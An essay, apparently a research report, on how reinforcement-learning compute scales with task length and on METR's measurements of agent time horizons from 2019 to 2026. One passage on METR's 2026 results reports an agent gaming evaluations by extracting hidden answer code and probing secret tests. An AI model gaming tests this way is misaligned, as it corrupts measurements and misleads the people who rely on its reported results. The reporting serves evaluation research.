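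The broader objection still stands, because the number of bits an episode supplies doesn't determine the cost of training unless one also knows how many bits the model needs. If a pretrained model needs only a few thousand well-chosen bits to learn to do long repairs, training on one bit per episode may be practical. Nobody in this exchange measured how many bits such a model needs.

Getting little information from each unit of compute also doesn't by itself make returns diminish faster. In a second essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark results from OpenAI's models to estimate that developers need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more compute when it answers. A constant inefficiency wouldn't explain such a poor rate of return. If each bit of information takes 10,000 times as much compute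 as in pretraining, so does each level of skill, but doubling the compute still yields the same improvement.

Returns get worse if episodes become longer during training. For instance, if episode length rises in proportion to the number of episodes so far, 100 times the compute produces only ten times as many episodes. This could account for part of Ord's estimate. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin.

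### Whether longer tasks must need more episodes

The noise bound applies to policy gradients. Other theorems concern what any learning algorithm would need, or what makes some long tasks easier than others.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, consider the most extreme case of rare success, a task with A possible actions at each of T steps where exactly one sequence earns a reward. With no hints along the way, a learner may have to try about half of the A^T sequences. For 50 steps with three actions each, that is about 4 × 10^23 episodes.

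In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes needed to learn a task must grow at least in proportion to the horizon, even in a small environment. Wang, Du and colleagues disproved this in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) with an algorithm that needs a number of episodes that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the horizon. In a small environment, a longer episode visits the same situations more often, so it provides more data. The algorithm records what happened after each action and reuses those records to simulate strategies it hasn't tried.

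Their theorem assumes a limited number of situations and actions, rules that stay the same throughout the episode, and rewards that add up to at most 1. It also doesn't account for computing time, and the number of strategies the algorithm has to simulate grows exponentially with the size of the environment.

In *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and Yang (2021) removed even the logarithm under similar assumptions, but the number of episodes in their result grows exponentially with the number of situations. Ten situations with two actions each could require more than 10^13 episodes.

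Neither result is very informative about a language-model agent, because the agent's situation includes all the text it has read and written. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion different two-token texts, and an agent almost never returns to exactly the same situation. For large environments, Wang and colleagues knew of no theorem that avoided polynomial growth with the horizon, except where actions have fully predictable results.

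The theorems are also about the number of episodes, not the number of steps. Li and colleagues note that the number of steps must still grow at least in proportion to the horizon. Cotra's formula assumes a fixed number of episodes, each of which takes more compute as it gets longer. These results therefore challenge the idea that long tasks need more episodes, but they don't contradict Cotra's multiplier.

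Laidlaw and colleagues explain why many long tasks are easier than the worst case. They use "effective horizon" to mean roughly how many actions ahead an algorithm must search exhaustively before it can judge what follows by acting at random. This differs from Cotra's effective horizon length.

Their algorithm tries every sequence of the next k actions. It follows each sequence with random actions until the end of the episode, repeats this m times, and averages the scores. It then fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. The effective horizon, H, is k + log_A m for the best choice of k and m, where A is the number of available actions. For a task of length T, the algorithm takes T² × A^H steps in total, which grows exponentially with H but only quadratically with T.

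If only one exact sequence earns a reward, H is about as long as the task. If every correct action earns a point, H grows at most with the logarithm of the number of steps. The same is true if the agent receives all the points together at the end, because random play after a good action still scores better on average than random play after a bad one. A late reward therefore doesn't necessarily make a task difficult, but an all-or-nothing reward that an agent almost never earns by chance does.

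Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on 155 game environments with horizons of 10 to 200 steps. In about two-thirds of them, k = 1 was enough, meaning that the action with the best average result under random play was also the optimal one. The effective horizon also predicted how many training steps PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, would need. Its rank correlation with the number needed was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case bound. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the worst-case bound is about 10^25 training steps. The effective horizon of at most 10.2 implies about 200 million, and PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million.

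This analysis assumes that actions have predictable results and that the agent chooses from a fixed list. Calculating the effective horizon requires a complete map of the environment, and the measure doesn't account for an agent applying what it learned in one situation to another. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to environments with chance events and to neural networks, if the networks predict well in situations like those they trained on.

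Nobody can map every situation a coding agent might meet, so its effective horizon in this sense is unknown. But the definition also works with a pretrained policy in place of random play. An agent that often completes a repair from a promising halfway point can learn which early actions lead there, even if the only reward comes at the end. The same 300-action repair can therefore have a shorter effective horizon for a strong model than for a weak one.

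## Experiments on how training cost changes with horizon length

In theory, the amount of training an agent needs could rise in proportion to the horizon, much faster than that, or hardly at all. To find out, researchers have to lengthen a task without changing what the agent has to learn. Hilton and colleagues, then at OpenAI, did this in 2023 with a toy task whose horizon they could set directly. They first needed a way to compare how much training different games require.

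### Scaling laws for games

Scaling laws for language models relate compute to prediction error, which falls smoothly as compute grows. Game scores change less smoothly as compute grows. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent gets one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for finishing the level. It needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to score 15 or 20.

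Hilton and colleagues therefore replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the least compute with which any model in the same family can reach that score. If the cheapest way to score 10 takes 10^15 FLOP (an invented figure), every model that scores 10 has an intrinsic performance of 10^15, however much compute its own training took. Performance on the most efficient runs then rises in line with compute by definition. How it depends on model size and experience remains an empirical matter, and they found that

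I^−β = (N_c / N)^α_N + (E_c / E)^α_E

Here I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters and E is the number of interactions, or steps in the environment. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each environment. The first term on the right is the shortfall from too small a model, and the second is the shortfall from too little experience. Language models follow a law of the same form.

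The law held in all three groups of environments, once they excluded the start of training:

- Procgen is a set of video games with computer-generated levels. They used three of the games, in easy and hard modes, for 200 million interactions each.
- Dota 2 is the battle game that OpenAI's earlier system had played. They used a one-against-one version, for 14 to 83 billion interactions.
- The toy task uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The agent sees a digit, names it and immediately gets a point if it is right. Training lasted about 34 million interactions.

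These results bear on two parts of Cotra's formula. One is α, the exponent that links data to model size. The best model size for a given compute budget grew as the budget raised to a power between about 0.4 and 0.8. Cotra's α of 0.8 implies a power of 1/1.8, or 0.56, which is within that range, but the range corresponds to values of α from 1.5 down to 0.25. If we extrapolate from ten million parameters to Cotra's 3 × 10^14, those two values of α give data requirements that differ by a factor of about two billion, as much as her whole range of horizons. Hilton and colleagues caution against taking their exact exponents literally, partly because they did not tune a separate training run for each compute budget.

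The other part, a task-specific multiplier, could plausibly be in the thousands. For compute-efficient training, a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on MNIST with the shortest horizon. This comparison can't show that horizon length causes the difference, though, because Dota 2 differs from naming digits in almost every way.

### A fixed cost plus a proportional one

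In the MNIST task, each digit is random, so the agent's answer affects only the point it gets for that digit. With a horizon of 1, the algorithm credits the answer with that point alone. With a longer horizon, it also credits the answer with points for later digits, which the answer did not affect. Hilton and colleagues trained models at ten horizons from 1 to 256 by changing the discount rate. The digits stayed the same, and only the amount of irrelevant credit changed.

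That credit is pure noise. For a horizon of h steps, its variance is

(h + 1/h − 2) / 4

times the variance of a single reward. This is zero at a horizon of 1, about 2 at 10 and about 64 at 256. The rest of the noise in an update comes from the task itself and doesn't depend on h. Since twice as many samples can offset twice the variance, they predicted that

samples needed = a + b × h

where a and b depend on the model and on the level of performance it has to reach. They then counted the interactions that models of different sizes needed to reach 99% accuracy. The counts followed the predicted straight line closely, except at short horizons and for larger models. At the very shortest horizons, a longer horizon even reduced the number of interactions, which they suspected was due to poor training settings.

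To illustrate why the fixed part matters, suppose a is 1,000,000 and b is 1,000. A horizon of 10 steps then requires 1,010,000 samples and a horizon of 1,000 steps requires 2,000,000, so making the horizon 100 times longer only about doubles the number of samples. Going from 1,000 steps to 100,000 raises it to 101 million, about 50 times as many. Cotra's formula would multiply the number by 100 in both cases.

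Her multiplier is therefore a good approximation only when the proportional part is much larger than the fixed part. Hilton and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether this is true of any realistic tasks. They described their result as validating and refining Cotra's analysis, since at long enough horizons compute does rise in proportion, without any change in the exponent. (The measured exponent did fall, from 0.80 to 0.66, but they attributed this to larger models not having trained for long enough.)

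The experiment's support for Cotra is narrower than that, because it reproduces the shape of her formula by a different mechanism. On MNIST, feedback comes after every digit, and noise causes the whole increase. Cotra preferred to keep noise separate from the horizon. Her multiplier represents the extra compute needed when training has to wait for feedback, and the experiment provides little evidence about that.

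The digit experiment also leaves out sparse reward, as Hilton and colleagues point out. Random guessing names one digit in ten correctly, so the agent always has some successes to learn from. Their analysis doesn't cover tasks where an agent must explore, or work up through easier versions, before it gets useful feedback. Such tasks could take far more training than the straight line predicts.

Later work with language models suggests that this omission is large. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports that only about 0.2% of attempts were usable for training with sparse outcome rewards, against about 95% with the method it introduces. These figures give an idea of how much experience can be wasted, but they don't imply a 475-fold saving in compute, because a model learns more from some attempts than from others.

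*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) comes closer to measuring what Cotra's definition describes, which is how hard it is to tell whether a small change to a model helps. It made small changes to a 4-billion-parameter model and compared the rewards on Sudoku puzzles that take at least 5, 10 or 15 moves. On the longer puzzles, rewards were lower and differed less between versions of the model, so it was harder to tell from the final result which changes helped. Training cost also depended partly on the algorithm. Agents trained with GRPO took more and more unnecessary turns, while agents trained with the alternative method stayed close to the shortest solution.

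### The horizon length hypothesis

A researcher at Epoch AI named Cotra's assumption in *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that the compute needed to learn a task is proportional to the task's horizon times a power of the model's size, with the same exponent for every task. Balancing a pole on one's hand gives feedback in under a second, while running a company gives it over months or years. If the hypothesis is right, learning to run a company could take up to 100 million times as much compute as learning to balance a pole, with a model of the same size.

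The researcher's main objection is that developers don't have to train on the long task from the start. They can train the model on a related task first, which is called transfer, or on progressively harder versions of the task, which is called a curriculum. Most of the training can then have short feedback loops.

Suppose a model needs a million data points (again, the numbers are invented). If each takes eight hours, the total is 480 million minutes of experience. If the model can instead learn from a million one-minute data points followed by 1,000 eight-hour ones, the total is 1.48 million minutes, about 324 times less, so the length of the task no longer determines how much experience the model needs.

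Cotra had made a similar point when she averaged the horizon over all of a model's data points. The Epoch researcher was more pessimistic than she was that anyone could estimate that average. Measuring it by experiment requires careful tuning, and even leading laboratories had at first got the scaling exponent for language wrong. The alternative is to reason about the task, which requires knowing how much of the learning happens in short loops, and nobody knew how to work that out for a job like running a company.

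The post describes its conclusion as weak. It says the hypothesis may hold for direct training, without transfer or extra rewards, and suggests applying it separately to each phase of training. In the comments, the researcher leaned towards shorter horizons because developers had already turned many long tasks into short learning problems. This is a good argument against estimating training compute from a task's duration, but it doesn't show how much compute a curriculum saves.

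### Building long problems from short ones

*H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) tested a curriculum of increasingly long problems. It chained school maths problems together so that the answer to one supplied a number in the next. The model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, got a reward only if the last answer was right. Under the curriculum, it trained on single problems, then chains of two, and so on up to five. Other copies trained with the same compute on single problems only, on chains of five only, or on a random mix of lengths.

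| Training | One problem | Chain of two | Chain of three | Chain of four | Chain of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum up to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

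Training only on the long chains made the model worse at them, while the curriculum nearly tripled its success rate. The random mix did worst of all even though it also included short chains, so the order of the problems mattered as well as the presence of easy ones.

Motwani and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of learning in which the ratio of learning signal to noise is proportional to the number of attempts times the success rate. If the success rate falls exponentially with chain length, direct training on long chains needs exponentially many attempts. With a curriculum, the model has nearly mastered the earlier steps before each new one is added, so the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows only in proportion to length. The proof assumes that each step has its own separate parameters and that the model doesn't forget earlier steps, neither of which is literally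 true of a neural network.

The results weaken the case for a large multiplier on the task's full length, but at the end of the curriculum the model still failed on nine in ten chains of five problems. Motwani and colleagues could match the performance of an even split with data shifted moderately towards short chains, but only by training on more tokens in total. That option helps a developer who lacks long tasks more than one who lacks compute.

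The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that long tasks are just short tasks in a row. The original model solved 82.8% of single problems, so with independent errors it should have solved 68.5% of chains of two, but it solved only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues infer that chains require extra skills, such as keeping track of intermediate answers, and that a model can't learn these from single problems. Chaining can also put awkward numbers into the later problems, which could explain some of the gap.

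### The same rules with more moves

In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) removed more of these complications. They kept the rules and the kind of reasoning the same across tasks and varied only how many actions the agent had to take, for instance by changing the number of empty cells in a Sudoku. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, according to labindex, a site that indexes AI research.

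Extra length alone made training severely unstable. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding successful sequences and of assigning credit within them. This is the clearest evidence here that length itself makes training harder. It also suggests that a forecast using a simple multiplier can be too optimistic, because a multiplier implies that enough compute will eventually produce the skill, but an unstable run can get worse the longer it continues.

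Developers can avoid much of the difficulty of training agents on long tasks by reducing the number of decisions the agent makes. They can give the agent "macro actions", which bundle several steps into one, or divide the goal into subgoals. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports more stable training and better performance with these methods on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. A Sudoku with 40 empty cells takes a person the same time however the agent is set up, but an agent that fills four cells at a time makes ten decisions instead of 40. The added difficulty therefore depends on how the developer sets up the task, and human working time is a poor guide to it.

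Agents trained with these shorter horizons also did better on longer versions of the tasks without further training, which Kim and colleagues call horizon generalisation. If this holds widely, a developer can avoid much of the extra training that long episodes require by training on shorter ones instead.

Training on short tasks doesn't always carry over to longer ones. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained a Qwen3-1.7B model on correct examples of four-step tasks until it completed every four-step test. The model then completed 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step tasks. Accumulating errors explain only part of the drop, because even when all the earlier steps were correct, the model chose the right next action 69% of the time in the eight-step tasks and 50% in the sixteen-step ones. The result doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues,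 since this model learned by imitation and the longer tasks also gave it more intermediate material to handle. The results on chained maths problems fall in between. After training on chains of up to five problems, the model solved 2% to 4% of chains of six to eight, up from less than 1%.

### Limits on the length of an episode

Developers can also control length by capping the number of turns an agent takes. *Elastic Horizon* tested caps from 10 to 80 turns on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and shopping. A 7-billion-parameter model solved about 17% of tasks in at least one of eight attempts with a cap of 10 turns, and about 60% with a cap of 30. The success rate stayed level between 30 and 60 turns, while the compute used in each training step kept rising.

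A cap that is too high can also hurt training. On a second benchmark, which tests whether models call software functions correctly, a cap of 50 turns made training unstable and gave an average success rate of 60%, compared with 67% for a cap of 15. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes a similar problem with research agents, whose performance under a fixed cap of 75 turns declined as training went on, even though the training loss was still falling. Early in training, agents that had lost track of the task filled the remaining turns with poor actions. The remedy was to start with a lower cap and raise it as the agent improved.

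*Elastic Horizon* automates this. The algorithm gradually moves the cap towards a target ten turns above the length that 90% of recent successes stay within. On AppWorld, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way reached an average success rate of 78%, compared with 66% under a fixed cap of 50 turns, and used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step.

These results are useful to developers but have little bearing on Cotra's multiplier. Raising the cap to 60 turns doesn't lengthen a task that takes 30, so the plateau doesn't show that longer tasks take little training to learn. A 25% saving is also very small compared with the thousandfold range of each of her horizon bands.

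### When a thousand times more data is not enough

The strongest evidence that a long horizon can keep more data from helping comes from robotics. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings instead of its own attempts. They used four simulated tasks: moving a set of cubes, solving two button puzzles and walking a humanoid body through a maze. For each task they recorded up to a billion steps, 1,000 times the usual amount.

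None of the four standard methods tested solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the cubes. Performance often levelled off well below 100% even as more data was added. A network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, improved performance on some tasks but did not solve them reliably.

Park and colleagues traced much of this to the way many such methods learn values. The algorithm adjusts its estimate for each situation to match its own estimate for the next one, so an error near the goal spreads back through every earlier step. They tested this on a simulated combination lock of 256 to 4,096 positions, where any wrong action sends the agent back to the start. One version of the algorithm looked one step ahead and another looked 64 steps ahead, which cuts a chain of 4,096 estimates to 64. As the lock got longer, the one-step version deteriorated faster. Its individual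 updates were about as accurate as the 64-step version's, but its final estimates were much further from the true values. A larger network or a lower learning rate made little difference.

Looking further ahead also helped on the robot tasks, as did splitting the agent into one part that chooses a subgoal and another that reaches it. SHARSA, which combines both ideas, was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, although it did not master all of them.

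Cotra's multiplier was too low for the standard methods, since even 1,000 times more data was not enough for them to handle the longer horizon. But a different algorithm did much better with the same data, so the amount of data needed depends on the algorithm as well as the task. The finding may not apply to language-model agents trained with GRPO, which has no critic and so can't accumulate this kind of error.

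### From small models to frontier training

These experiments are all small by the standards of frontier AI. The largest network Hilton and colleagues trained had about 130 million parameters, and all their models learned from scratch. They estimated that even an infinitely wide network would need 100 to 1,000 times as much Dota 2 experience as a person, and they expected pretraining to narrow that gap. The language models above had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and their tasks took at most a few dozen turns, compared with 300 actions for the payment fault.

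Noisy credit and rare success should be problems at any scale, but the length at which they become serious will differ between models. The 3-billion-parameter model in *H1* solved 3.6% of chains of five, too few for direct training to work. If a stronger model solved 99% of single problems and its errors were independent, it would solve 95% of chains of five, and its success rate would fall to 3.6% only at chains of about 330 problems. The errors in *H1* were not independent, so the true length would probably be shorter, but it could still be many times five.

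The size of the multiplier at the frontier is harder to infer. Measuring it would require training the same strong model to the same success rate on tasks of several lengths, with the best available curriculum for each, and comparing the compute used. Hilton and colleagues did something similar for naming digits, over horizons of up to 256 steps. For software tasks that take people hours, the available evidence is indirect and comes from what frontier agents can do and how much compute their developers used.

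## How long a task agents could complete, from 2019 to 2026

METR has the longest record of what frontier agents can do on software tasks. The time horizons it measures have grown very fast, but how far to trust them depends on the details of its method.

### From test results to a time horizon

METR begins with tasks that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues used 170 such tasks for the original paper. Sixty-six are single steps that take a developer up to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97 take between one minute and 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The other seven are research problems in machine learning, each with a fixed length of eight hours.

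METR then pays professionals to attempt the tasks under a timer, with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours. The original paper drew on more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Outside the single-step tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR had no usable human time for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated one for each.

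Next, each agent attempts every task about eight times. Some tasks give a score instead of a pass or fail, so METR sets a pass mark for them at human level. On the eight-hour research problems, the pass mark is the average score people reach in seven to nine hours.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, using the logarithm of the human time. The formula can be written as

odds of success = (h / t)^β

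Here t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the odds are one to one, which is a 50% chance. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of four tasks.

| Human time | Successes out of ten | Success rate on the fitted curve |
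|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 | 91% |
| 1 hour | 7 | 68% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 32% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 9% |

The best fit is h = 2 hours and β = 1.09. The 50% horizon is therefore two hours, although none of the tasks is that long, and the 80% horizon is about 34 minutes. For a less consistent agent with the same 50% horizon but β = 0.5, success would fall more gradually as tasks got longer, and the 80% horizon would be 7.5 minutes.

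To estimate how much the result depends on chance, METR repeats the fit 10,000 times on random resamples of the task families, the tasks within them and the attempts at each task, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. The interval accounts for the chance that METR happened to pick easy or hard tasks, but not for error in how long each task takes a human.

### The seven-month doubling

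GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, which METR added after first publishing the paper in March 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date for 12 frontier models and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

The two end points alone give a similar doubling time. The length of task agents could complete grew from two seconds to 110 minutes in a little over six years. That is a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings of about 6.3 months each. This is slightly faster than the fitted line because o3 was well above the trend. Kwa and colleagues took o3's result as a hint that growth had sped up.

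The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, but they doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. Agents were therefore becoming more reliable on short tasks about as fast as they were starting to manage longer ones.

A sample of failed attempts gives some idea of what had changed. In 12 of 31 cases, GPT-4 failed because it repeated an action that had not worked before. The later OpenAI model o1 failed for this reason in only 2 of 32 cases and gave up too early in 16, though its failures were on harder tasks.

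### New tasks and a correction

By the end of 2025, the best agents could do most of the tasks, and few of the remaining ones were long enough to measure differences between strong agents. In January 2026, METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a task was confusing or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

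METR retested 14 models on a new version of its task suite. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite to about three and a half hours. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made recent growth look faster.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
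|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the first row uses their old results in both columns.)

The estimated growth rate depends more on the starting date than on the task suite. On Time Horizon 1.1, horizons grew about 3.6-fold a year measured from 2019, sevenfold a year from 2023 and 17-fold a year from 2024. The estimate that starts in 2024 deserves the least weight because it is based on the fewest models.

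In March 2026, METR removed a penalty on steep curves from its fitting software because it had made every curve a little too flat. For strong agents, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons had come out too long. METR (2026) found that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14 and a half hours to 11 hours 59 minutes.

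That result was already close to the limit of the suite, which had no task longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned on the graph that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating also made horizons difficult to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent setup. In one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its early submissions to uncover the secret tests. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts, so no single number described the model well.

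### Horizons of a working week

METR released its next suite, TH2, on November 20, 2026, with results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), TH2 adds tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old suite, and more open-ended tasks that test judgment.

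The length of the checkable tasks that agents could complete kept growing. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information and puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon had grown 72,000-fold since GPT-2. That is just over 16 doublings in less than eight years, or one every 5.8 months on average. Under Cotra's formula, if agents had to learn from whole tasks, this increase in length would multiply the compute needed to train them by 72,000, all else equal.

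The table below shows the growth for each model. The 80% horizons for o3 and GPT-5 come from the original suite and are probably lower than the newer suite would give. The forum user tdo (2025) relayed these figures from METR's report on GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | under 1 second | Original |
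| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 2 seconds | Original |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds | Original |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9 minutes) | 37 seconds | 1.1, before correction |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour (32 minutes to 1 h 46 min) | – | 1.1, before correction |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) | 20 minutes (original suite) | 1.1, before correction |
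| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) | 25 minutes (original suite) | 1.1, before correction |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) | – | 1.1, before correction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min (5.3 to 66 hours) | just over 1 hour | 1.1, corrected |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | measured by May 2026 | unreliable (16-hour limit) | – | 1.1, corrected |
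| GPT-6 Astra | measured by November 2026 | about a working week | – | TH2 |

### What a horizon of a week doesn't mean

In its January note, METR describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate, so a horizon of a working week doesn't mean that the agent runs for a week.

METR also bases its task lengths on people new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the code. Kwa and colleagues checked how much this matters using real changes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took five to 18 times longer to fix the same issues than the people who maintained the code, and the agents' performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. By that ratio, an eight-hour task for a contractor would take a maintainer between about half an hour and an hour and a half. An employer who reads "eight hours"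 as a day of an experienced employee's work could therefore expect far too much of an agent.

The horizon also doesn't measure the share of a job that an agent can do. Most jobs include work with other people and goals that no program can score, and many tasks are worth handing over only if the agent's success rate is much higher than 50%. METR points out that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work automated. An agent might need help half as often, but its remaining mistakes will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

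METR can't measure the horizon at 99% reliability, though it would be useful to know. Measuring it would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and nearly all of them would have to be free of errors, because even a perfect agent couldn't reach 99% if 2% of the tasks were broken.

### How far off the levels could be

The data are weakest on how long humans take to complete long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that last eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. The other 26 times are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of tasks in the whole suite.

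Measured times are noisy too. Using tasks that several people completed, METR calculated that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of the task's true length. For estimated lengths, the factor is four. With errors that large, the tasks listed as longest will include many whose length METR overestimated, because an overestimate moves a task up the list. A rough correction for this lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

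METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task times, which shortens the measured horizons. If one person finishes a task in three hours and another gives up after six, METR records three hours. It excludes the failures because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the length of the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that including failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. It also found that if METR's human times are all off by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

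The choice of tasks can matter as much. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that developers can't train on them, but about 15% are public. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine. Nearly all of the difference comes from a few machine learning problems where the agent has to make something run better, which Opus 4.6 is especially good at.

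Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. A logistic curve predicts that a strong agent will almost never fail a very easy task, but real agents occasionally do, and fitting those failures flattens the whole curve. METR tested this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, despite the better record, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. With other reasonable curves, the 50% horizon differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two.

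The 80% figures are more doubtful than that range suggests. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) argues that they are wrong by an order of magnitude. METR calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought". It isn't an independent measurement, because the same two numbers, h and β, determine both horizons.

Cotra didn't take Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally, because the suite had few long tasks and many of their lengths were guesses. But of the 19 tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, the agent solved 14 at least once and four reliably, so it could clearly do some work of that length even though its exact horizon was uncertain.

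Even a 2.3-fold error in either direction would matter little for the comparison with Cotra's 2020 model. The estimated growth since GPT-2 would change from 72,000-fold to between 31,000-fold and 166,000-fold. An error of that size would have a larger effect on growth rates estimated over shorter periods.

### How firm the growth rate is

Many of these errors shift every horizon by a similar factor, which doesn't change the doubling time. If people need half as long for every task as METR thinks, every horizon is also half as long, and the line on the graph moves down without changing its slope. METR also notes that its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so even errors that grow with task length would have little effect on the long-run trend. ErnestScribbler confirmed this for errors in the human times, finding that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version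 of the analysis.

An error only in the longest tasks is more serious, because only the newest models' estimated horizons depend on them. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, raised this concern about the apparent speed-up in 2025. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon doubled about every 4.6 months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were six hours instead of 12, that doubling time would rise only to 5.2 months. But from o3 in April 2025 to Opus 4.6, the same change would raise the doubling time from 3.9 months to 6.4, and most of the speed-up would disappear.

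ErnestScribbler described a related bias that the public data can't confirm or rule out. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and true growth would be faster than the graph shows. So the lengths of the longest tasks could be overestimated or underestimated.

The measured growth rate can also depend on the tasks used. The move to Time Horizon 1.1 cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, and METR thinks the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty. For the same reason, the 3.6-month doubling time from the November suite can't be compared directly with the 89 days or 131 days from January. All three recent doubling times are much shorter than the original seven months.

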